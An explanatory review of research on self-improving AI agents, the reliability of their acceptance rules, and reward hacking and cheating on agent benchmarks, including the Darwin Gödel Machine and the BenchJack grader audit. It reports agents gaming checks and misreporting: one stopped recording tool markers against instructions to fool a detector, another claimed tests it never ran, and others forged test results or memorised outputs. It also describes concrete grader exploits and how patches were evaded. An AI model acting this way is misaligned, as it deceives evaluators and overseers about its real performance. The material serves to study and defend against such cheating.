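Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting the type of tree cover on a plot of land from measurements such as elevation and soil. The task was to distinguish one type from all the others. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, proposed eight configurations of a standard machine-learning pipeline, each with at most two settings changed. The language model stayed the same, so this is a simple kind of self-improvement. The researchers ran each rule with 30 random seeds and two evaluation set sizes, and estimated each change's true gain on 50,000 held-out examples.

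Five of the rules accepted the candidate with the largest positive gain on the evaluation set, but differed in which configuration the proposer edited next. Under empirical best-of-K, the proposer always edited the current system. The DGM-style rule imitated the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that keeps an archive of its own earlier versions, and the other three also used archives. The PACE-style rule required each candidate's gain to be significant at the 5% level, and the Bonferroni-style rule divided that 5% by 1,600.

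| Rule | True gain, 2,000 tasks | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain, 10,000 tasks | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical best-of-K | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| SICA-style | 6.36 | 12.3 | 72 | 6.56 | 12.5 | 62 |
| DGM-style | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 | 4.03 | 7.2 | 18 |
| Elite | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 6.85 | 13.7 | 59 |
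| Niche-elite | 6.46 | 12.3 | 71 | 6.37 | 12.4 | 44 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

REUSE made no false promotions among 274 accepted changes, while about a fifth of the changes that best-of-K accepted on 2,000 tasks were false promotions. The two rules ended with almost identical gains.

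REUSE could match best-of-K with so few promotions because it improved a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it to the evaluation set only occasionally, instead of testing eight candidates in every round. In a follow-up with ten new seeds, it made about four submissions per run. With one candidate per submission, the factors of $K$ disappear and $t$ counts only submissions, so the threshold for a fourth submission after three promotions is about 3.1 points instead of 6.0. The draft could also collect several small improvements before a test. An accepted change was worth 2.2 points on average under REUSE and 0.5 under best-of-K. When Sun and colleagues removed the drafts and tested one candidate in every round, the system accepted only one change per run on 2,000 tasks.

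The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the acceptance rule and a different search. Four lucky runs, which gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, also raised the average to 7.02. No run under any other rule gained more than 7.44. The other 26 runs averaged 6.5, and the follow-up with ten new seeds averaged 6.4.

### What the guarantee buys

On this task the guarantee added little or no accuracy. False promotions were frequent under best-of-K, but the worst lost only 0.89 points, and later improvements more than made up for them. The guarantee also added little in another experiment, where Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples so that more bad drafts would reach the evaluation set. The sign test rejected all nine drafts that had no true gain and accepted 47 that had one. A version that accepted every draft untested made six false promotions in ten runs but ended with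 a similar true gain.

The guarantee does make the record of changes reliable. A developer who wants to know which changes helped, or to reuse them in another system, can trust all 97 changes that REUSE accepted on 2,000 tasks. Best-of-K kept 390 changes, including 75 useless or harmful ones that cannot be identified from its scores. Reliability matters more if each version goes into use as soon as the system accepts it, or if one bad change can do serious damage.

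REUSE also gives a lower bound on total progress without any fresh data. The better of its two bounds averaged 3.1 points on 2,000 tasks and 5.3 on 10,000, when the true gains were about 7. A developer who can get 2,000 fresh tasks could more simply compare the first and last systems on them. If the two systems differ on 15% of tasks, this single comparison would usually give a lower bound within about 1.5 points of the true gain. The bound from REUSE is therefore most useful where new tasks are expensive.

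All of this evidence comes from one classification task with easy, exact grading. Sun and colleagues leave coding agents and the further training of language models to future work. REUSE also controls only one metric, so its guarantee does not cover other properties. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the method to secondary metrics such as safety and cost.

### PACE, a less strict test

The PACE-style rule did nearly as well as REUSE with a much simpler test. It made four false promotions in 30 runs on 2,000 tasks and three on 10,000, where its true gain was nominally the highest. Testing each candidate at the 5% level could have produced far more false promotions, so probably most of the proposals were clearly worse than the current system.

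The original test, from *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), treats each decision as a series of bets. The system starts with a wealth of 1. Whenever the candidate and the current version disagree on a task, it bets half its wealth that the candidate is right. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The system accepts the candidate as soon as its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha=0.05$, so eight wins in a row are enough. If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ to $\alpha$. The system can therefore check after every task and stop early.

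This limit applies to each candidate separately, so the expected number of false promotions can grow with the number of candidates. It also assumes that the candidate doesn't depend on the tasks. ZayxShawn acknowledges both points and treats reuse of the evaluation set as an empirical question.

ZayxShawn's experiments used small Qwen models that revised their own instructions, with 40 reused tasks to decide which changes to accept and 120 fresh tasks to check those decisions. In one setting, the starting instructions contained a harmful sentence, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. PACE accepted only that change. A greedy rule, which accepted any rise in the score, made about three changes per run, of which 30 to 42% were false. In another setting, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The greedy rule then made 13 to 21 changes per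 run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made less than one change per run. False changes seem to do more harm when there are few real gains to offset them. These figures come from three to five seeds, and 120 tasks are too few to tell a small gain from no gain, so some of the "false" changes may have been slightly useful.

The fixed bet prevents PACE from detecting small gains. PACE bets half its wealth each time, so its wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% of them is better than the current version, but the wealth still tends towards zero, however many tasks there are. A smaller bet would detect such candidates, but slowly. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them.

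### Why research agents overfit so little

After 1,600 proposals, best-of-K's final score on its 2,000 evaluation tasks overstated the true gain by just 0.43 points. The majority-vote attack on Kaggle leaderboards would have produced a false gain of about 19 points with as many submissions. One explanation, from *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), is that the strategies that succeed in machine learning are short. A strategy that can be described in a few words can't contain much information about individual evaluation tasks.

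They tested this with agents based on Anthropic's large language model Claude Opus, on eight datasets ranging from census records to image generation. One agent, the explorer, searched for a good model with full scores from an evaluation set. A second agent summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens, or word fragments. A third received only this summary and the training data, and tried to build an equally good model. It came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Without the summary, it only matched the explorer's first attempt. A 16-token summary was enough to convey a language-model recipe with about 30 unusual choices, but an eight-token summary was not.

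The 5% margin is generous, since at an accuracy of 95% it allows a loss of almost five points. The formal guarantee is also weak. For 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and an evaluation set of 5,000 tasks, the bound allows an error of about 20 points. It also applies to the third agent's model, not to the explorer's.

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each model beat the best one so far. On all eight datasets, its held-out performance matched or slightly exceeded that of an explorer that saw full scores. Withholding the scores, as REUSE does, may therefore do the search very little harm. The restriction also means that much the same count of histories bounds how far the scores of the explorer's own models can be from their population performance. With at most 50 models and 5,000 tasks, the first model's score is within 2.4 points of its population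 performance, and the seventh improvement's is within 4.7. Unlike REUSE, this procedure accepts any rise in the score, so it limits the error in each score but doesn't prevent false promotions. Best-of-K on Covertype, for example, had a small total error but many false steps.

The agents could overfit when the conditions encouraged it. Bertran and colleagues gave explorer agents direct access to the evaluation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. On some tasks, the researchers also shrank the evaluation set or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the score was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the explorer had trained on the evaluation examples. Agents working from summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, and failed on 6 of the 64 others. A failed reproduction could therefore warn of overfitting where no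 held-out set exists.

Both the compression argument and REUSE rely on the proposer having no information about the evaluation tasks beyond the feedback it receives. A language model whose training data included the tasks violates this assumption. Bertran and colleagues point out that their explorers improved gradually and that very short summaries failed, which would be surprising if the models had memorised the answers. They accept that only datasets newer than the model would properly address the concern. The risk was slight on Covertype because the proposer could change only eleven settings, none of which could hold a memorised answer. But a coding agent that edits its own prompts and tools can write memorised answers into them.

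## The Darwin Gödel Machine: selecting self-modifications by score

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits its own prompts, tools and control code, and selects among the modified versions by their scores on a coding benchmark. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program described by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007 that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change helps. Such proofs are not feasible for an agent that runs on a large language model, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with test scores.

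### An archive of agents

The first agent consists of a language model with fixed weights and two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. The DGM puts this agent in an archive and then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
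3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts benchmark tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

The score matters mainly in the first step. The probability of picking agent $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score between 0 and 1, and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045 and the two are about equally likely to be the next parent.

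Weak agents always have some chance of being developed further. The ancestry of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, includes two changes that lowered the score. An acceptance rule like REUSE would have rejected both. An archive also makes a false promotion less harmful, because the older agents remain available as parents.

Testing is expensive, at about $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, so the DGM does it in stages. Each child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a child that passes then attempts another 50. It attempts 140 more if it solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, a child must solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to move on to a set of 50.

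### What 80 iterations achieved

Each iteration produced one child. After 80 iterations, the best score on the SWE-bench subset had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, a human-designed agent built around the same language model, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain was real. The first agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. The best agent scored 7.3 points higher on the 50 tasks than on the full benchmark. That gap is close to one standard error for 50 tasks (6.5 points), and picking the best of many candidates could plausibly produce it.

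The SWE-bench figure comes from tasks that were also used to help choose the agent, so it is probably somewhat too high as well. The tasks are a narrow sample. All 200 come from three software projects, and 153 come from Django, a web framework.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. In one version, the first agent made all the modifications, so the modifying agent never improved. In another, the DGM had no archive and always modified its latest working version. They also tried a greedy version that kept the archive but always picked the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

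| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modify the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive has the clearest effect. Without it, one bad modification handicaps every later one, and the system made almost no progress. The other differences are less certain, partly because a 10-point gap on Polyglot is only five tasks. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for the reduced versions. The full DGM also cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench as either of the first two alternatives.

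### Transfer to other models and tasks

The proposer in this system has far more information than REUSE would allow. The prompt for o1 includes the benchmark's private tests for the failed task and the parent's results on them, so a proposal could in principle contain the answer. The prompt asks for general improvements only, and Zhang and colleagues found no memorised answers when they read the logs and code changes. They also tested the evolved agents in new conditions:

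| Evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

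The third row is the best evidence against overfitting. The agent from the SWE-bench run had never encountered Polyglot, yet it scored nearly as well there as the agent evolved on Polyglot. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker. A version evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks also did well in the other languages. Zhang and colleagues interpret the last two rows as evidence that the Polyglot improvements generalise to other models, but those gains of just over one point are too small to distinguish from chance. Many of the improvements may compensate for weaknesses of o3-mini, the model that ran the agents during the Polyglot search.

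The code changes are mostly sensible. The best SWE-bench agent can view a range of lines, replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and make several attempts at a task. But one change suits the benchmark better than it suits users. If a solution alters only test files, the agent discards it and starts again, making at most three attempts. This helps on SWE-bench, where a bug fix has to change the program itself. If a user asked only for new tests, the agent would throw away two correct answers and look for unrequested changes to the program.

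### Does a better coder make a better self-modifier?

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task. The DGM relies on this assumption when it chooses parents by their coding scores. It never measures how much a parent's children improve.

The version in which the first agent made all the modifications provides some support for the assumption that agents better at coding tasks are also better at modifying themselves. On SWE-bench, only 32.5% of the children that agent produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full DGM, and the best score soon levelled off. The early improvements also make the assumption plausible. Being able to replace one passage without rewriting a whole file helps an agent both repair other programs and edit its own code.

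Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tried a more direct test with AIDE², a system that improves an agent for machine-learning research. They had one of the improved agents propose the rewrites. It continued to find improvements, but the results were too noisy, and repeat runs too expensive, to establish whether it was better at this than the human-designed agent that normally proposed the rewrites.

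Some improvements could raise an agent's coding score without making it better at modifying itself. For example, an agent that makes three attempts at each bug and submits the best will solve more tasks, but it may be no better at adding a complicated feature to its own code. The score also doesn't measure whether an agent can recognise its own weaknesses, because o1 identifies them instead. Even if the DGM produced an agent with excellent judgement about what to change, the current design would not use that judgement.

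The assumption fails completely if an agent gains points without coding better, whether by exploiting the grader or through faulty tests like those found in SWE-bench. Such an agent gets more chances to reproduce, and its children start from code that contains the exploit.

### The missing markers

A grader exploit did appear when Zhang and colleagues gave the DGM a different goal, which was to find a way to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from making false claims about using tools. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

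The detector relied on markers that the agent's code recorded whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in text the model wrote itself, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to two points on each. It earned the first point if the log contained no false claims. It could then earn the second if the model used tools in every call. The agent's score was its average over the three tasks.

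In a run of 150 iterations, agent 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the detector. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use and then tried several fixes, such as deleting a claimed tool result when no tool had run. This deletion keeps invented results out of the agent's later work, but the language model may still produce them.

Agent 114 achieved the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped recording the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the false claims continued.

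The design had a known type of grader flaw. The agent under test produced the evidence for its own grade, and the grader treated missing evidence as success. More tasks would not have helped, because the exploit worked equally well on all of them. A safer design would record tool calls outside the code that the agent can edit and fail any run with an incomplete record. The DGM already prevented agents from changing the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, but it only instructed them to leave the markers alone.

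Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's scoring functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible, but give no rates. Hiding the functions was not enough in this run because the markers were still in the agent's own code. The researchers identified the exploit from the code change, while agent 114 scored higher than the agent that had made honest progress. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) shows that a benchmark can also be malicious by design and shape what a self-modifying agent builds.

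### Visible scores and held-back tests

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop study (reprinted in Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues' 2026 paper *SpecBench*), measured how often a gain on a visible score fails to carry over to a harder test. An agent repeatedly edited a program and saw only that score, while the researchers kept a second one hidden. They tested three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) in five configurations, with 100 steps per run and three runs per task.

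In 43 of the study's tasks, taken from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The visible score was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the hidden score was the training speed of a complete model that used it. The other ten tasks were algorithm problems from ALE-Bench, which draws on programming contests. Their visible score covered a few test cases, and their hidden score covered the full set.

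In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs, the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. The study calls all of these reward hacking, which is too broad. Suppose a kernel accounts for 2% of training time and the agent makes it twice as fast. Training time falls by only 1%, which measurement error could easily hide, although the agent did what it was asked. The rates therefore measure how poorly the visible score predicts the hidden one, and deliberate exploits are only part of the reason.

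On the kernel tasks, more search widened the gap between the success rates on the visible and hidden scores, from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. This suggests that agents made most of the real gains early and later increasingly found changes that helped only the visible score. If they had merely been slow to find real improvements, the gap should have narrowed.

The researchers tried to reduce the divergence by having the model review its own search history for signs of gaming. If it found any, the warning went into its later prompts. Three configurations triggered this review at random after each step, with different probabilities, and a fourth triggered it whenever the visible score reached a new best. The table gives the share of runs with a visible gain but no hidden one:

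| Review | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two configurations, reviewing 15% of steps and reviewing each new best score, reduced the divergence on kernels by 17 to 19 points. The 15% result needs replication, because there is no obvious reason why that rate should work when 10% and 20% do not. Reviewing each new best score is easier to justify, since exploits often produce sudden gains, but it made the algorithm results about 21 points worse. None of the configurations changed the visible score or how the search used it.

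More thorough visible tests also had mixed results. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to build complete programs from a written specification. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests checked features in combination. Adding combinations to the visible tests reduced the gap between the two pass rates from 35 points to 9 for a database, but increased it by 25 points for a compiler.

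In one compiler run, the search produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then discarded this compiler in favour of a program that had memorised the expected outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

### Selecting on hidden scores

AIDE² addresses this by selecting rewrites of its research agent by their hidden scores. The agent sees visible scores while it works on a task, then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. A rewrite replaces the current agent only if its average hidden score is higher. In a run with 99 proposed rewrites, the system accepted seven, and the hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

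Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on kernel tasks, which had played no part in selection. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for a human-designed agent. They say the system never explicitly optimised for this. But agents that tune their solutions to the visible score tend to get lower private grades, so selection indirectly discouraged reward hacking. It is more surprising that the improvement carried over to new tasks. The comparison does not isolate the cause, which would require a matching run that selected on visible scores.

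AIDE² still uses its private data as an evaluation set. But its final agent matched or outperformed the human-designed agent on four outside benchmarks, so any overfitting to the private grades did not cancel out the real gains.

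## BenchJack: searching ten agent benchmarks for flaws in the grader

Selecting on hidden scores, as AIDE² does, helps only if an agent must do the task to get a high hidden score. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched ten popular agent benchmarks for ways to cheat. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for flaws in the grader and write an exploit that scores as highly as possible without solving any task.

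### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues first reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes. Each class stems from a mistaken assumption about the agent or its output.

| Flaw | Mistaken assumption | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | The agent will leave the grader's files and programs alone | Grade in a separate container, on a copy of the agent's output |
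| Reachable answers | The agent cannot find the reference answers | Keep the answers off the agent's machine and the public internet |
| Execution of submitted code | Text from the agent is safe to run as code | Read it as data and check its format |
| Judge open to instructions | A model that grades answers will ignore commands inside them | Mark off the agent's text, remove instructions and cross-check the verdict with fixed rules |
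| Weak matching | An answer that contains the right word is right | Require exact matches for short answers and test the grader on wrong ones |
| Gaps in scoring logic | Every submission goes through the real check | Count errors as failures and run an agent that submits nothing |
| Trusted output | Logs and test results from the agent's environment are genuine | Recompute the results elsewhere |
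| Excess permissions | The agent will not use access that the task does not require | Remove administrator rights, and any network access the task does not need |

Some of these flaws are simple. NetArena, a benchmark for managing computer networks, had published 5,000 of its questions with the answers. WebArena, which tests web browsing, accepted some answers if they merely contained the right number, so one long list of numbers could pass many tasks. The grader for one part of AgentBench ran the agent's answer as code, so a single answer could replace the function that checked all later ones. Excess permissions seldom break a benchmark by themselves, but they make other flaws worse. On AgentBench, for example, the same answer could also have taken control of the computer that hosted the test.

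The classes overlap. SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's patch and the tests in the same container, so a patch could add a short configuration file that the test program loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass. Wang and colleagues list this exploit under shared environments in one place and under trusted output in another. Both labels fit, because the shared container let the agent alter the results and the grader accepted them without checking. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector for false tool claims also accepted the agent's output without checking it.

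Wang and colleagues turned the repairs into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that submits nothing. If it scores above zero on any task, the scoring logic has a gap.

### From reading the grader to beating it

BenchJack carries out an audit in three stages:

1. It maps the grader. The coding agent finds the scoring code, lists every task and marks each point where the agent's output enters the grader.
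2. It scans for flaws. The coding agent checks for each of the eight classes, with help from standard code-analysis tools, and records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects.
3. It verifies that the flaws matter. The coding agent writes an exploit, runs it on the benchmark and revises it to pass more tasks.

The third stage is necessary because a language model can report flaws that don't exist, while a score is easy to check. The exploit must run the unmodified benchmark through its official entry point, with a standard agent, and use only information and actions available to a model during a test. Where the benchmark comes with a working agent, a script replaces the language model and sends the exploit's commands to the agent. If a script that cannot solve problems gets full marks, then full marks on that benchmark are not evidence of ability.

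BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. Some of these flaws can't be exploited on their own, and the exploits confirm only the flaws they use. On nine of the ten benchmarks, the exploit passed 90 to 100% of tasks. On AgentBench, it passed 300 of 903 tasks, all of one type. Shared environments and trusted output were the most common causes, because one such flaw usually exposes every task.

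Two of the near-perfect scores seem to depend on a loose reading of the audit's rules. BenchJack's instructions forbade exploits that cheat by downloading files, but the MLE-bench exploit downloaded the original Kaggle data and worked out the hidden labels from it. On the WebArena tasks that use a model as judge, the script answered for both the agent and the judge, which a real agent could not normally do. Both benchmarks are still flawed, but their percentages are probably higher than an agent that follows the rules could reach.

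The audit also looks only for undeserved credit. It doesn't systematically search for tests that reject good solutions, such as the incorrect ones in SWE-bench.

### Why some repairs failed

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent patch each benchmark. The original exploits almost completely stopped working. When BenchJack searched the patched versions for new exploits, however, it found them on all ten:

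| Benchmark | Type of task | Exploitable at first | Exploitable after one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Web browsing | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | Network management | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | 90% |
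| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | 100% | 100% |

Most of the failed patches tried to protect a grader that still shared an environment with the agent, where any check depends on programs that the agent can change. On Terminal-Bench, the patch put secret random markers around the test output so that the agent could not forge it. But the agent had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, so it replaced the program that launched them, and its forged results appeared between the genuine markers. On SkillsBench, the patch deleted suspiciously small files from places where an exploit might hide, so the next exploit used files padded with comments to make them large enough to escape deletion.

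According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of a successful patch was whether the data the grader reads came from a process, user account or container separate from the agent's. As evidence, they cite the repaired SWE-bench Pro, which gave the agent no network access, made the grader's workspace read-only and interpreted the test logs outside the container. Only 23% of its tasks remained exploitable, compared with 80% on SWE-bench Verified. This difference is partly due to programming languages, so isolation may have helped less than the overall figures suggest. The new exploit for SWE-bench Pro worked only on Python projects, which supply about 266 of its 731 tasks, and it succeeded on 64% of those.

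Isolation also cannot protect answers that are already public. The MLE-bench patch moved the private labels out of the agent's container, but the test examples still had the same identifiers as the public Kaggle data, so the next exploit used those identifiers to match the two.

### Three rounds and no exploit

Wang and colleagues then spent three rounds patching the four benchmarks at the top of the table and searching them again. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and BenchJack eventually found no exploits on WebArena and OSWorld.

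That result depends on who is searching. After the first patch, a developer who tested only the old exploits would have concluded that nearly every benchmark was safe. The second search looked for new exploits and found them, and a third party might also find new ones in the final versions of WebArena and OSWorld. The attacker and the defender were both based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so they may have missed the same flaws. A more informative test would hide known flaws in a benchmark and count how many BenchJack finds. If it found nine out of ten, a later search that found nothing would be fairly reassuring.

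A patch can also make a benchmark harder to exploit but less accurate. One OSWorld patch gives a score of zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the virtual machine the agent controls. This blocks the exploit, but an agent that does the task honestly also gets zero. Wang and colleagues measured how exploitable the patched benchmarks were, but did not check whether honest agents still received the correct scores.

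### What models do without prompting

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an exploit written by an auditor doesn't show that models would use it. On FrontierSWE, where BenchJack could pass all 17 tasks, Shao and colleagues found evidence of misleading credit in only 4 of 42 actual runs. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, they found it in 67% of runs, mostly because agents looked up the paper containing the solution and copied from it. Their method misses some cases, but the difference makes sense because looking up a paper is a normal step in research, while replacing the grader's programs takes a deliberate plan.

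The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts both as cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". NIST explains that this depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. A model that looks up an answer because nobody told it not to has therefore still cheated.

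Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search the records of past evaluations for runs that had succeeded by cheating. The rates they found are lower bounds. On Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles, agents looked up solutions online in 0.3% of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, agents found newer versions of the code in 0.1% of runs and gamed the grader in 0.2%. Agents cheated in 4.8% of runs on an internal benchmark of known security vulnerabilities, sometimes by crashing the target server without using the intended vulnerability.

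Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode reported far higher rates of cheating on Cybench in *Every Model Cheats*. They ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks and audited every run with a model judge, a pattern search and human review. When given no instructions about cheating, the models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks, and 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating.

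The two audits divide by different totals. NIST's rate is the share of all runs that succeeded by cheating. By that measure, Dreadnode's rate is 78 out of 506 runs, or 15.4%, which is still about 50 times as high. Several differences could explain the gap. Dreadnode gave its agents web-search tools and, in this condition, no rule against looking up solutions. It also counted any search for the puzzle's solution as cheating, even if the search found nothing useful. Its models were also newer.

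Rules probably account for much of the difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets explicit limits in its security tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and The Decoder gives the rates as 7.8 to 14.1% of runs. Three of the five models were also in Dreadnode's study. Their rates were 9 to 14% at AISI. At Dreadnode, they were 22 to 57% without instructions and 9 to 30% when the models were told to solve the puzzle legitimately. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

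A model that cheats on a task may still be able to solve it without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated scores by up to five times, because GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but only two of them cleanly, meaning without cheating. When they told it not to cheat, it passed eleven, nine of them cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, eight of them clean, to 20 clean passes. Across all models, the pass rate was 41.5% without instructions against cheating, and the clean pass rate was 34.4% under the strictest instructions. If that clean pass rate is a fair estimate of ability, cheating added about 7 points to the average score, less than half of the 15 points they attribute to it. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so results for individual models could easily differ by four tasks by chance.

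### Instructions, locks and judges

Instructions are the easiest defence to add. Kouremetis and colleagues tested a short request to solve the puzzle legitimately and a stricter warning with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. Models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks without instructions, 18.6% with the request and 8.5% with the warning. Under the warning, web searches for solutions fell from 161 tasks to 25, but attempts to read answers or grading files from the agent's own environment rose slightly, from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never made such an attempt without instructions did so under the warning. In seven runs, a model mentioned the rule and then broke it.

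A locked grader does not depend on the model's cooperation. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents a machine-learning project that contained its own grading script and test data. To lock the grader, they ignored the agent's copy of the script and computed the score with a clean copy from outside the project. A separate defence stopped the training program from reading the test data. They tried each defence against scripted attacks and against ordinary agents whose only instruction was to improve the score:

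| Defence | Scripted attack on the grader succeeds | Scripted use of test data succeeds | Ordinary agents corrupt the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Locked grader | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Blocked test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each defence blocked only one of the two routes. The 50% rate for ordinary agents is less informative. Atinafu and Cohen ran two agent designs equally often, and the rate was exactly half with both language models, so one design may have edited the grader in every run and the other in none. Both models were also small and old by 2026 standards.

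Locking the grader increased the median running time of ordinary agents by 25 to 31%. In runs where the agent changed nothing, both defences together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen explain that editing the project triggers more evaluations and trusted checks. The added time therefore depends on how the agent works, and a developer should measure it on realistic runs.

Evaluators can also look for exploits after a run. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily write the expected outputs into their programs or edit the test files. A model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous exploits, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests did expose a compiler in SpecBench that had memorised its answers, but a judge that read the program would probably have noticed this too. Held-out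 tests are more useful when a program looks legitimate but fails on new cases, although they cannot show whether the cause was an exploit or an ordinary bug.

Judges are less reliable on long runs. Kouremetis and colleagues found that theirs overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added the pattern search. Asking the model itself is also unreliable, since AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. If a self-improving system uses a judge's verdict to decide which changes to keep, it selects partly for changes that satisfy the judge, and would keep a change that hides an exploit from the judge as readily as one that removes the exploit.

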